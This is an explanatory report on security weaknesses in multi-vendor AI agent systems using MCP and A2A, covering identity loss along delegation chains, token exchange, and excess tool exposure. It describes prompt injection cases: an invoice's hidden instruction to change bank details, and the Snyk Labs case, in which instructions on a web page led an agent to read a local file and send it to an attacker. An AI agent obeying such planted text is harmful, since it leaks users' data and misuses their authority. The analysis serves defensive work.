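# Architectural weaknesses in multi-vendor agent systems: identity, audit trails, revocation and shared responsibility

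## How agents from different vendors are connected

In a multi-vendor agent system, AI agents, tools and data services run by different companies work together on one request. The companies that supply these parts are the vendors, and the organisation that uses the agents for its own tasks and data is the deployer. For example, a deployer might buy a general assistant from one vendor. That assistant might hand specialised work to a second vendor's agent, which reads and changes records in a third vendor's software. Developers can now build these links with two open standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent give work to another.

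An agent is software in which a language model works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. The model only produces output. A surrounding program, which the framework calls the harness, turns that output into actions and feeds the results back. When an agent "pays an invoice", the model writes a request and ordinary software sends it, usually with a credential attached.

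The loop makes access harder to manage because an agent chooses each call as it runs, partly based on text it has just read, whereas a conventional program makes the calls its programmers wrote. The user's initial instruction is also less precise. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), an OpenID Foundation white paper, contrasts a button click, which is a clear, recordable sign of what the user intends, with a scanned invoice that a user uploads with a spoken command. The agent has to infer from the invoice and the command how much authority the user meant to give.

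### MCP: from agent to tool

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 to reduce the number of connectors developers have to write between AI applications and tools. Connecting ten applications to twenty tools takes 200 connectors if each pair needs its own, but only 30 implementations if each application and each tool implements a shared protocol once. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman et al., 2026), a security analysis of A2A that also covers the basics of MCP, describes this as a move from N × M connectors to N + M. An MCP server can offer tools (functions that an agent can call), resources (data it can read) and prompts (reusable templates).

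There are three software roles. The host is the application the user interacts with, and it coordinates the model and keeps the conversation. The host creates a client for each connection, and each client talks to exactly one server. The server provides access to files, a database or an outside service. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. An accounting server should therefore receive a function name, its arguments and any context it needs, while the rest of the conversation stays with the host. This helps protect confidentiality, but it also leaves the server with little information for judging whether a request makes sense.

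Each MCP version is named for the date of the last change that broke compatibility with earlier software, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. The current version is 2026-07-28. The project locked a release candidate on 21 May 2026 and published the final text on 28 July. The main change is that the protocol is now stateless. Under the previous version, a client opened a session and attached a session number to every later request, which tied the client to one running copy of the server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Now each request carries everything that any copy needs to handle it.

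Each request includes a client identity, which identifies the program making the call but not the person behind it. In the example that the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers published with the final release, this identity consists of the name "my-app" and a version number. A server that has to keep state between calls can issue an identifier, such as a basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument.

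MCP is widely used, but its adoption is hard to measure. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits, four times as many as earlier in the year. Downloads include repeat installations and automated builds, so they are a poor measure of the number of working agents.

### A2A: from agent to agent

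Google introduced A2A in April 2025. Lotfi and colleagues describe MCP as vertical, because the host controls the server that supplies its tools, and A2A as horizontal, because the agents are autonomous peers. In their typical deployment, an orchestrating agent splits up a job and hands out the parts. It uses MCP for its own company's databases and A2A to delegate billing or compliance review to agents that other organisations operate.

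An agent has to find another agent before it can delegate work to it. Each A2A agent publishes an Agent Card, a short machine-readable file at a standard web address. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must include the agent's name, description, version, technical capabilities, default input and output types, and skills, as well as the addresses and formats through which others can reach it. Optional fields include the provider's name, security schemes and a cryptographic signature. None of the listed fields is for naming the other suppliers on which the agent relies.

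The card is also self-asserted, meaning that the agent's operator writes it and nobody else has to confirm the skills it lists. A signature can verify who issued the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the agent performs a listed skill, such as reconciling invoices, well.

The calling agent reads the card, authenticates itself using a method the card lists, and sends a message. The remote agent either replies at once or opens a task. While a task runs, the remote agent can send updates and can pause to ask for more information or a new credential. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.

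The remote agent's internal workings are hidden from the caller by design. An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* listed among its goals that agents should cooperate without access to each other's internal state. Lotfi and colleagues call this principle opaque execution, meaning that the caller cannot see the remote agent's reasoning, memory or tool calls. This makes commercial sense because a vendor can sell the use of an agent without exposing how it works. However, the caller has no way within the protocol to check what the remote agent did with the data it received.

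The current A2A specification is version 1.0, but software for version 0.3 is still around. The version rules allow for this by treating a request without a version header as 0.3, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide to the protocol. MCP also lets clients and servers support several versions at once. Two companies in the same chain may therefore be using different versions of the same protocol.

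The Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts, now oversees both MCP and A2A. Anthropic donated MCP in December 2025. Google had handed A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported its move to the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026. Techzine describes a Governing Board for strategy, budget and membership policy, and a Technical Committee. A2A's more than 150 partner organisations include direct competitors. Shared governance gives them some assurance that no single rival controls the standard, but it does not put anyone in charge of the agents that use it.

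### Tokens, scopes and the single hop

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. A hotel receptionist does both when he checks a guest's passport and then issues a key card that opens one room until Friday. For agents, South divides authentication into two parts. A service needs to know which agent software is calling, as well as which user is behind the agent and what that user agreed to delegate.

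An access token works like a digital key card. It is a credential, usually short-lived, that lets its holder use a service within stated limits, called scopes. A token with the scope "files:read" lets an agent open files, but changing them requires another scope, such as "files:write". A refresh token is a second, longer-lasting credential that software can use to obtain new access tokens without asking the user again, so an agent can keep working overnight.

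OAuth is the widely used framework for issuing such tokens, and it lets a person give an application limited access to an account without handing over a password. In Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the procedure for a remote server runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent's client calls the MCP server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply points to a document that names an authorisation server, the system that issues tokens. The reply should also list the scopes that the request needs.
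2. The client identifies itself to the authorisation server and opens a browser window. Its request names the one MCP server for which it wants access.
3. The user signs in and approves.
4. The authorisation server returns a code through the browser. The client exchanges the code for an access token and sometimes a refresh token.
5. The client attaches the access token to every request, and the MCP server checks that the token is valid, that it is meant for this server and that its scopes cover the action.

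If the token's scopes are too narrow, the server can reply with the ones it needs, and the client can request a broader token. The client requests the old scopes along with the new ones so that it keeps the permissions it already had.

Authorisation is optional in MCP, so all of this applies only where the developer has chosen to use it. A server that runs on the user's own machine and communicates through standard input and output is supposed to take its credentials from the local environment instead.

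The grant from this procedure covers a single hop, from one client to one server. An MCP server must not accept a token meant for another service or pass a caller's token along, because otherwise any server in a chain could reuse its callers' tokens in places they never intended. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) security guidance, tying a token to one server works only when the authorisation server supports it. Under this rule, a server that needs a further service must present some other credential there. South found in October 2025 that MCP had not fully standardised this step and that developers often relied on custom solutions. A2A also works hop by hop, with each agent authenticating only to the next.

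In their roadmap, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers write that authorisation "assumes a person with a browser at consent time", but that the caller is increasingly an agent acting for someone who isn't there, or an agent that starts sub-agents which should have less authority than it does. For now, servers work around this with pasted keys and long-lived refresh tokens. The maintainers plan a standard way to handle agent identity and delegation and aim to publish the next version of the specification on 30 March 2027, though they describe the roadmap as current thinking and not a commitment.

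### An invoice passes through four suppliers

In a hypothetical case, an employee in a company's finance department asks vendor A's orchestrating agent to match last month's supplier invoices against payments and correct the records where the two disagree. The employee has signed in to A with a company account. A's agent finds vendor B's invoice agent through its Agent Card and opens an A2A task, using a token that identifies A. B's agent plans the work and calls tools on vendor C's MCP server, using a token that identifies B. C's server translates each call into a request to accounting service D, which holds the company's ledger.

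For that last step, C uses a token that D issued to it months earlier, when the company's finance administrator approved the connection in a browser. C also keeps a refresh token, so nobody has had to approve the connection again. The chain depends on the employee's sign-in and three separate tokens, each valid for only one link.

| Party | What it runs | What it sees | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
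| The company (deployer) | Its staff accounts and sign-in system | The employee's request, A's answer, its own records in D | The employee's account, its use of A, C's connection to its ledger in D |
| Vendor A | The orchestrating agent | The request, the employee's account, the task it sends to B and B's reply | Its own agent, the employee's session, further tasks for B |
| Vendor B | The invoice agent | The task from A, its own agent's plan, its calls to C and their results | Its own agent, A's access to it, its calls to C |
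| Vendor C | The MCP server | Tool calls from B, the records that pass to and from D | Its server, B's access to it, its own use of the tokens for D |
| Service D | The ledger and the interface to it | Requests from C on the company's account | C's tokens, C's access to D for all customers |

No row covers the whole chain. A can ask B to cancel a task, but B's software has to stop it, and A cannot see whether B's agent has already sent a change to C. The company can cut C off from its ledger if someone there remembers that the connection exists, but it may have no contract with B. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from federated governance, in which several organisations work under agreed rules and each loses the power to act on the whole system. The invoice chain is at best federated, and only if the five parties have agreed on some rules.

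This layout creates several weaknesses even when every supplier's software works as intended. D may be unable to tell which employee or agent caused a change to the ledger. B's agent may be able to call every tool on C's server, including tools unrelated to reconciling invoices. Each company keeps its own logs, which may not combine into one account of what happened. If the employee's company closes the employee's account, C's tokens for D can keep working. The software that turns an A2A task into MCP calls can lose or change the task's limits. Two vendors may each assume that the other, or the deployer, has made a necessary check. When something goes wrong, stopping it may require quick action by companies that have never dealt with each other.

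## How the original requester's identity is lost along a chain of agents

In the invoice example, an employee asks vendor A's agent to correct some records, and vendor C's server eventually changes the company's ledger at service D. D can identify C as the source of the change, but not the employee who requested it or the agents at A and B that passed the request on. Identity dilution is this hop-by-hop loss of verifiable information about who made a request and who passed it on.

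Information about the original requester is only useful if the recipient can verify it. A's agent could write the employee's name in its message to B, and B's agent could repeat it to C. But C couldn't check the name, and either agent could have got it wrong or made it up.

### Theft, impersonation and the confused deputy

Identity dilution can happen even when everyone follows the rules, unlike credential theft, in which a thief uses someone else's token or password. In the invoice chain, each company uses only its own tokens.

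Impersonation is harder to separate from dilution because the word has two meanings. It usually means falsely claiming to be someone else. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), an internet standard also known as RFC 8693, uses it for a legitimate arrangement in which one party receives a token with some of another party's rights, and services that accept the token can't tell the two apart. If A's agent impersonated the employee in this sense, B would see only the employee, whereas in the invoice example it sees only A's agent.

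A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone misleads into using its authority on their behalf. Suppose a supplier's invoice contains a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank details, and B's agent obeys it. The agent is who it claims to be and has permission to edit records, but it has used that permission for the supplier. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, notes that OAuth does not prevent this, because it only confirms that the token is valid and has the right scopes.

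Dilution makes a confused deputy harder to stop. D could refuse the change if the request identified the original requester as an employee who may match payments but not edit bank details. Identifying the employee wouldn't help if they did have permission to edit bank details.

### Why trust does not pass along the chain

Companies that connect agents in a chain often rely on transitive trust, which means accepting a party because someone already trusted accepts it. The argument behind it has three premises and a conclusion:

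1. A accepts B.
2. B accepts C.
3. Anyone who accepts a party also accepts the parties which that party accepts.
4. Therefore A accepts C, and A's data and authority may reach C.

The first two premises can be true, since A may have a contract with B, and B may have tested C's server. The third premise is false because companies accept suppliers for particular purposes and on particular evidence. B may have chosen C for customers whose invoices contain nothing sensitive, while A's customer is a hospital whose invoices name patients. A's checks on B don't cover C's handling of patient data. A may not know that C exists, since A2A hides B's internal workings.

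A narrower premise would be more reasonable. A could authorise B to choose suppliers for invoice matching, on condition that the suppliers keep the data in one country and never change bank details. Contracts with subcontractors often work this way. But then someone has to check that C meets the conditions, so the request must carry its purpose, its limits and a record of the parties it has passed through.

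Software in the invoice chain checks the first premise when B verifies A's token and the second when C verifies B's token. No software checks the third, but A's data and authority still reach C.

### What each company can verify

The table follows the request from the employee to the ledger. It shows only what each recipient can verify from the credential it receives, and leaves out names that an agent might include in its message.

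| Party | What the caller presents | What the party can verify about the employee | What it can verify about earlier agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | The employee's company sign-in | Who the employee is | No agent comes before it |
| Vendor B | A token that identifies A | Nothing | A sent the task |
| Vendor C | A token that identifies B | Nothing | B made the call, but nothing about A |
| Service D | A token that D issued to C months ago | Nothing, though D knows which finance administrator approved the connection | C made the request, but nothing about A or B |

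The employee's identity is lost at the first hop between companies, and each later hop loses the identity of one more agent. The only person D can connect with the change is an administrator who approved C's access months earlier and may have since left the company.

This affects permissions as well as records. The employee might have read-only access when using D directly, while C's token allows changes. By going through the chain, the employee can get D to make a change it would otherwise refuse. Many finance departments require one person to enter a payment and a different person to approve it. D can't enforce that rule if both requests arrive from C with the same token.

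### How companies identify their agents now

In the invoice example, each company's agent or server has its own token. In practice, several agents may share one key, or an agent may run under an employee's account. The agent's own identity is then missing from the first hop.

Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, and that the rest use shared API keys (45.6%) or inherited human credentials. An API key is a fixed secret that software sends with each request, so a service can't tell apart two agents that use the same key.

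The origin of these percentages is unclear. Claw Times credits the 45.6% to a Gravitee survey, citing VentureBeat. The Nexus Guard, in *45.6% of AI Agents Share Credentials*, credits both percentages to AGAT Software and describes a survey of more than 900 executives and practitioners. Gravitee (2026) published *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, so it is a plausible source, and AGAT may have been quoting that report. Gravitee sells software for managing agents, so it benefits if companies worry about agents.

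The accounts also differ on what the 45.6% measures. Otsuka and colleagues report it as a share of organisations, while The Nexus Guard reports it as the share of technical teams that use shared keys for authentication between agents. Subtraction would put inherited human credentials at 32.5%, but only if all respondents chose one answer from the same list. Shared keys appear to be common, but the figures are too uncertain to give a precise rate.

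Two other surveys found similar problems. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), fewer than half of the more than 300 security executives surveyed could confidently say where their agents were, what they could access or what they were allowed to do. The report also describes a reliance on shared credentials with broad permissions. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 84% of organisations doubted they could pass an audit of their agents' behaviour or access controls. Okta and Strata Identity, which commissioned the Alliance's survey, both sell identity software, so the agreement between the surveys is weaker evidence than it would be if their sponsors had no commercial interest in the results.

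*AIP* (Prakash, 2026), a proposal for a new identity protocol, cites a 2025 scan in which the security company Knostic found that none of about 2,000 MCP servers required authentication. Without authentication, a server can't verify even the agent directly before it in the chain. The result doesn't show how many of the servers held anything worth protecting.

### Why following the A2A specification is not enough

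A company can replace shared keys with separate ones, but even careful companies lose the requester's identity when they connect agents through A2A, according to Lotfi and colleagues at Purdue University and the University of Texas at Dallas. Their A2ABreak tool, which they presented in September 2026, checks the text of the A2A 1.0.0 specification for flaws. Any flaw in the specification affects every product that follows it, however well the product is programmed.

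A2ABreak uses language models in three stages, with human checks in between:

1. It extracts 929 statements from the specification, such as the conditions a task can be in and the rules for moving between them.
2. It takes the 283 statements that describe conditions or moves and builds a finite-state machine, which is a map of every state an interaction can be in and every permitted step between states. After the tool removes duplicates, the map has 37 states and 76 transitions.
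3. It searches the map for sequences of permitted steps that defeat one of the specification's own security goals. It then tries to disprove each candidate by looking for a rule that would prevent it.

Five runs produced 17 candidate flaws, and the automated check rejected one. Three of the researchers then reviewed the remaining 16. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate, and rejected four because an existing rule already prevented them. Precision was 73.3%, or 11 of the 15 distinct candidates they reviewed. For comparison, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without the map. It proposed nine flaws over two runs, and all nine failed the same automated check.

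Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of all real flaws that a method finds. With a precision of 73.3%, that score requires a recall of 100%. No complete list of A2A's flaws exists, so the real recall is unknown. The precision figure is easier to interpret, although the people who judged the candidates had also built the tool.

#### Multi-hop identity loss

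One of the 11 confirmed flaws is identity dilution in A2A itself, which Lotfi and colleagues call multi-hop identity loss. A2A authenticates each hop separately and its messages don't carry the identity of the user or client, so each agent can identify only its immediate caller.

The problem gets worse when an agent pauses a task to ask for another credential. The request travels back along the chain to the user, but A2A defines no field for the agent that needs the credential, the original requester or the number of agents in between. In the invoice example, the employee would see a request that appears to come from A, even if C had made it. The service that issues the credential would have no more information about the request's origin than the employee has.

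The same gap affects the credential on its way back. The specification requires agents to protect credentials in transit but doesn't identify each credential's intended recipient. The protocol doesn't stop an intermediate agent from keeping the credential and using it for something else.

Lotfi and colleagues count a party as fully compliant if it meets every requirement (MUST), follows every recommendation (SHOULD) and turns on every optional safeguard (MAY), including signatures on Agent Cards. Multi-hop identity loss remains even then, because none of these rules covers passing on the requester's identity. Agent A can use the signature on agent B's Agent Card to check who published the card, but the signature gives B no information about A's user.

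Lotfi and colleagues argue that the rule belongs in the A2A protocol because every participant has to enforce it. They anticipate the response that A2A's designers deliberately left this to other standards such as OAuth, but they don't accept a vague reference to implementers as a design choice. Their argument is convincing for chains that cross companies, because A could add the employee's identity to its tasks, but B would have no duty to pass it on. A company that runs all of its own agents needs a protocol rule less because it can impose one itself.

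The researchers also wrote a mathematical model of delegation and checked it with software. The software found a case in which the requester's identity was lost with A2A's existing protections, but found none with a signed record of the chain. This confirms the logic of the finding if the model represents A2A accurately.

Lotfi and colleagues reported this flaw and one other to A2A's maintainers. They say the protocol's Technical Steering Committee has responded and is working with them on changes to the specification, but they don't describe the committee's position or give a date for the changes.

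#### Conversations without owners

The other flaw they reported concerns stored conversations. An A2A agent can keep information from several tasks under one context identifier, so a client doesn't have to repeat its preferences or earlier approvals. Each task belongs to the client that created it, and the specification requires agents to check this ownership, but contexts have no owner and the specification requires no such check for them.

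Another authenticated client that knows a context's identifier could therefore start its own task in that context. The agent could use the first client's business data in its answers to the second, and the second client's messages could influence the first client's later results. The agent has verified both clients, but it has no record of which one owns the conversation. Lotfi and colleagues propose that agents record each context's creator and refuse any client the creator hasn't authorised. A company that runs an A2A agent can add this check without waiting for a new specification.

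### Repair by token exchange

Lotfi and colleagues suggest addressing multi-hop identity loss with a signed record of the requester and the chain of agents, and name OAuth Token Exchange as one way to provide it. This standard lets a service exchange a token it has received for one that suits the next service. The service sends the authorisation server a subject token, which identifies the person it is working for, and can add an actor token, which identifies the party that will act. A subject token alone leads to impersonation. If the service sends both, the server can issue a token that names both parties, but its policy determines whether it does.

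If everyone in the invoice example used token exchange, C might present a token like this to D after three exchanges:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://ledger.example",
  "scope": "invoices:read invoices:correct",
  "sub": "employee-417",
  "act": {
    "sub": "vendor-c-server",
    "act": {
      "sub": "vendor-b-agent",
      "act": {
        "sub": "vendor-a-agent"
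      }
    }
  }
}
```

The "iss" field names the server that issued the token, and "aud" names D as the service that should accept it. The first "sub" names the employee as the subject. Each "act" names an actor. The outermost is C, which is making the request, and the innermost is A, which acted first.

With this token, D could check whether employee 417 may correct invoices and whether C may act for that employee. Jones states that a service must base access decisions only on the token's main fields and the current actor, and that earlier actors, here A and B, are "informational only". If the company had banned B, D could see B's name in the token but could not refuse the request for that reason without violating the standard.

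D also has to trust the authorisation server for the list of earlier actors, because the standard doesn't require A or B to sign its own entry. The server must validate the subject token and the actor token, but the standard doesn't require it to check that both came from the same task. A server that skips this check could issue a token recording a chain of delegation that never happened.

The token exchange standard allows the nested record shown above but doesn't require it, so D has no assurance of receiving one. Prakash's claim that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain is therefore too strong. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that no production-ready standard lets every service along a chain trace authority back to the person who started it. They add that services have no shared vocabulary for comparing scopes. For example, C's server may have a scope called "reconcile"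 and D one called "ledger:write", and software can't determine whether the second is narrower than the first.

Two other safeguards limit what an agent can do with a token it handles. An audience-restricted token names the service that may accept it, for example in the "aud" field, so other services should reject it. A sender-bound token works only for a party that can prove it holds a particular secret key, so B couldn't use a copy of a token bound to C's key.

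Lotfi and colleagues recommend both safeguards for credentials that travel along an A2A chain. These safeguards prevent an agent in the middle from reusing a credential, but they do not restore the original requester's identity. D already knows that C is making the request, and a token bound to C's key only confirms this.

### Repair by a chain of signatures

In Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), each party signs its own part of the record. For the invoice task, the company's system would create a token whose first block sets the permitted actions, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations. A would add and sign a block that names B and gives the reason for delegating. B would do the same for C. D could then check every signature with the parties' public keys, without contacting a central authorisation server.

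Each block can narrow the authority in the block before it but not widen it, a rule known as attenuation. Suppose A received permission to read and correct invoices but passed only the read permission to B. If B then tried to give C permission to correct them, D's check would fail. AIP lets an agent narrow the token itself, whereas in ordinary OAuth the agent has to ask the authorisation server for a narrower one.

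Prakash tested two implementations of AIP on a single laptop:

- **Size and speed:** Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes to the token, and verifying a chain of five took less than a millisecond.
- **Delay in a working system:** In ten runs with two agents that used Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to a task that took about 2.7 seconds.
- **Resistance to misuse:** AIP rejected all 600 attempts to misuse tokens, while ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six types of attempt.

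The first two results suggest that speed is not an obstacle. The third is weaker than it looks, because it consists of six tests that Prakash repeated 100 times each. The two types that ordinary tokens missed were breaches of AIP's own rules, which limit the number of delegations and require a stated reason for each one. AIP checks only that the reason isn't blank. It also does not stop an agent from misusing its legitimate permissions, or several agents from colluding.

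Prakash acknowledges that AIP has not run in production with real users. It would also need wide adoption to be useful. In the invoice example, D would have to require AIP tokens, because as long as D accepts the token it issued to C months ago, C can keep using it and D learns nothing about the employee. Token exchange has the same limitation.

### Repair across company boundaries

Token exchange is simplest when one authorisation server recognises every party. The invoice chain has no such server. The company and D each run their own, and D has no particular reason to accept tokens issued by B's server.

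*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman et al., 2026) extends token exchange to cases where an agent and the service it calls use different authorisation servers. The agent asks its own server for a signed grant addressed to the service's server, which checks the grant and issues a token for the service. For longer chains, the draft repeats this procedure at every boundary and carries the identity information forward each time. By 21 August 2026 the draft was in the RFC Editor's queue, the last stage before publication as a standard.

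The procedure gives companies a common way to pass on an identity, but each authorisation server still has to trust its neighbours. D would accept a statement about the employee from C's server, which accepted it from B's, which accepted it from A's. The third premise of the transitive-trust argument therefore applies to these servers too. D has better information than before, but can't independently check most of it.

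*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) relies on an identity provider that both sides already trust. Many companies have such a provider, a service through which employees sign in to all their work applications. If employees use the same provider for A and D, A can get proof of the employee's identity from the provider and exchange it at D for a token. D can then identify the employee without relying on A's claim about who they are.

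This suits two applications that the same company has bought and connected to its sign-in system. It suits B and C less well, because the company didn't choose them and may not know about them. To include them, the company would have to register them with its identity provider, and it would then at least know about them.

The IETF's *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026), another draft, addresses the smaller problem that different kinds of token have no common way to describe a delegation. It defines one format for the "act" field and explains how key binding applies to current and earlier actors. Companies would need something like this to read each other's delegation chains reliably.

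### Whether the whole chain should be visible

Suppliers may object to all of these repairs because a complete chain reveals business relationships. D learns from the token above that the company uses A and that B uses C. B may regard its choice of C as a trade secret, and D may compete with one of them. An employee's name is also personal data that a supplier several hops away may not need to see. Jones recommends that companies include only the necessary information in a token, and mentions a pseudonym for the user as one option.

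*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, draft of June 2026) is a more detailed proposal, under which companies would choose one of three levels of disclosure for each piece of work. Full disclosure would show D the whole chain (the draft's example is an emergency change to critical infrastructure). Subset disclosure would show D only the actors that the authorisation server selects, such as A and C (the example is a regulated review of a merger). Actor-only disclosure would show D only C (the example is a bank's processing of wire payments).

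At each level, companies could also require every actor to sign a record of its step, cryptographically linked to the previous step. If the companies kept these records, an auditor could later verify a chain that D never saw.

Hiding actors limits the decisions D can make. D can refuse requests that have passed through B only if the token reveals B. If a token lists A and C, D can't conclude that A called C directly or that only two agents were involved.

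Prasad and colleagues also acknowledge that the authorisation server issuing the tokens still sees earlier actors, even those it hides from D. Their answer therefore works only if the suppliers can agree on who runs that server. The company is a natural candidate, since the request comes from its employee and changes its ledger. But B sells to A and may have no contract with the company, so B might not want the company to know which suppliers B uses.

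## When agents can reach more tools than a task needs

Even if service D could identify exactly who had requested the invoice work, vendor B's agent might still have far more access than the work requires. Suppose vendor C's server offers 20 tools, all visible to B's agent, and the agent's token lets it call 14 of them. Matching invoices takes only three tools, which list invoices, list payments and correct a record. The others might export the customer list, change bank details or email a supplier.

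These numbers describe three sets of tools: those the agent can discover, those it is authorized to use, and those the task needs. Excess exposure is every tool the agent can discover or use but the task doesn't need. B's agent has 17 such tools and could call 11 of them.

Letting an agent discover a tool is less dangerous than giving it authority to use the tool, but it still carries risk. Each tool's description enters the model's context, so anyone who plants an instruction there can target more tools. Hiding a tool doesn't remove the authority to use it. If C's server doesn't check incoming calls, an agent that knows the hidden tool's name can still call it.

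Counting tools is a crude measure because one tool can do too much. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege, the principle that software should have only the access its job requires, at five levels. For the invoice task, they would cover:

- which tools B's agent can see
- whether the current step needs the tool it has chosen
- which invoice it may correct, and by how much
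- how much data comes back to the model, for example with bank details removed
- how much authority it passes to any sub-agent

A correction tool that accepts any change to any invoice is therefore too broad even if it is the only tool on the list.

### Six authorisation failures in MCP

In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues listed six authorisation failures in MCP. The current specification came out three months later, and the table compares each failure with it.

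| Failure | Relevant provision in the current specification | Does it remain? |
|---|---|---|
| After one login, an agent can use every tool on a server | Servers must have access controls and can demand particular scopes for an operation | Yes, on servers that don't check permissions for each tool |
| A tool that receives harmless-looking input can misuse the server's own privileges (a confused deputy) | Servers must validate inputs and accept only tokens meant for them | Yes, because a valid call can still serve an attacker |
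| One server holds the combined permissions of all its tools | No limit on how many permissions a server may combine | Yes |
| Records of calls lie scattered across separate tool logs | Conventions for passing on tracing identifiers | Partly |
| Agents can discover tools they should never see | A server may shorten its list to match the caller's scopes | Yes, unless the server uses this option |
| A call carries no proof of the consent or policy behind it | Requests can carry a token, but no reference to the user's decision | Yes |

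The list is still largely accurate because the July revision changed little here. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the authorisation changes as refinements that introduce no fundamentally new concepts.

A carefully designed server can prevent one login from giving an agent access to every tool. C could require one scope for correcting invoices and another for changing bank details, and refuse any call whose token lacks the right one. But authorisation is optional in MCP. The tool definition in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) also has no field for the scopes a tool needs, so B's agent may only learn that it lacks permission when C refuses the call.

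The way clients choose scopes can also produce a token that is too broad. If the server doesn't specify the necessary scopes when it first refuses access, the client is supposed to request every scope on the server's published list. That list is meant to contain only the scopes needed for basic functions, but the Model Context Protocol security guidance lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. If a server does this, a client that follows the recommendations will request every possible scope.

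The guidance defends this fallback on the grounds that general-purpose clients rarely know enough about a server's field to choose scopes themselves, so the authorisation server and the user should decide. That is a fair description of the clients, but the user may not know enough either. A finance administrator who sees a list of unfamiliar scope names and wants the software to work has little reason to question any of them. The guidance also warns that users may instead abandon the connection because the list looks excessive.

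During tool discovery, a server may show different tools to callers with different scopes, but the list must not depend on the connection or on earlier requests. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records this rule as part of the removal of sessions. If B uses the same token to match invoices and to register new suppliers, C has to show the same tools for both tasks. To fit the list to each task, either B must use a separate token for each one or the host must filter the list before the model sees it.

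C can't tell whether the employee wanted a correction or a hidden instruction in an invoice caused it, because a call carries no link to the consent behind it.

### Why exposure grows when servers are combined

Suppose one server has 12 tools that read private data but none that send data out, and another has five that send data out but none that read private data. An agent connected to only one of these servers can't read private data and then send it out, but an agent connected to both can follow any of the 12 reads with any of the five sends, which makes 60 possible pairs.

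More generally, if each server *i* has *rᵢ* reading tools and *sᵢ* sending tools, the number of pairs is:

- **with each server used separately:** r₁s₁ + r₂s₂ + …
- **with all servers connected to one agent:** (r₁ + r₂ + …) × (s₁ + s₂ + …)

A third server with three reading tools and two sending tools allows only six pairs by itself, but adding it to the other two raises the total from 60 to 105 (15 reading tools × 7 sending tools).

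A security team that reviews the original two servers separately would not find the dangerous pair. The vendors would miss it too, because MCP's design keeps each server from seeing the others.

The number of pairs shows how many opportunities an attacker has, not how likely an attack is. Most of the 60 pairs would never occur, but an attacker needs only one. The count is more useful for deciding where to put controls. Requiring approval for the five sending tools covers all 60 pairs, while removing one reading tool eliminates only five.

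#### The Snyk Labs case

Snyk Labs, the research group of a software security company, described a real case of this kind. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it as its main example. An agent had access to two MCP servers. One fetched web pages, and the other converted files, including those on the user's computer, into Markdown, a simple text format.

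The user asked the agent to summarise a web page, which contained hidden instructions. The model treated them as part of its task. The agent used the conversion server to read a local file, then used the web server to send the contents to the attacker.

Fetching a page, converting a file and contacting a web address were all normal uses of the tools. Zheng and colleagues agree with Snyk's advice to harden and isolate each server, but point out that checking either server alone would miss the route between them. The system lacked a rule that text from the web must not authorise the agent to read a local file and send it out. Neither server could apply that rule because neither had access to the whole sequence.

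Zheng and colleagues treat both servers as working correctly, but the file converter may have been flawed. Snyk's security advisory *Files or Directories Accessible to External Parties Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package, versions* (2025) reports a high-severity file-exposure flaw in a server that does the same job, though it isn't clear whether this was the server in the case. Even if the converter had been limited to one approved folder, the agent could still have leaked that folder's contents.

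#### Tools with the same name

When an agent uses several servers, a call can also go to the wrong company. Tool names in MCP only have to be unique within one server, so a deployer's own document server and an outside vendor's server may both offer a tool called "search". The specification recommends that clients distinguish tools with the same name, for example by adding a prefix, but doesn't require it. If the client calls the vendor's tool by mistake, the vendor receives a query about the deployer's internal documents.

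*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) includes a case study that measures how often agents run the wrong provider's tool under different rules for choosing between servers. The paper attributes such errors to the lack of a mandatory check that ties a tool to its provider.

### Skills that nobody has verified

An agent using MCP can get a list of the tools it may call, but through A2A it sees only the skills listed on another agent's card. For example, Vendor A can read that Vendor B's agent reconciles invoices, but not which of Vendor C's tools that agent will use. Vendor A therefore can't tell how much excess exposure its request creates further along the chain.

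The listed skills may also be false, since the operator writes them and a signature on the card proves only who published it. Lotfi and colleagues list unattested skill claims among the 11 flaws they confirmed in A2A.

An operator could sign its own name to a false claim that its agent checks medical invoices. A hospital's agent might then send that agent patient records and get back invented results. Every message could comply with A2A, so no error would appear, and other agents might rely on the results.

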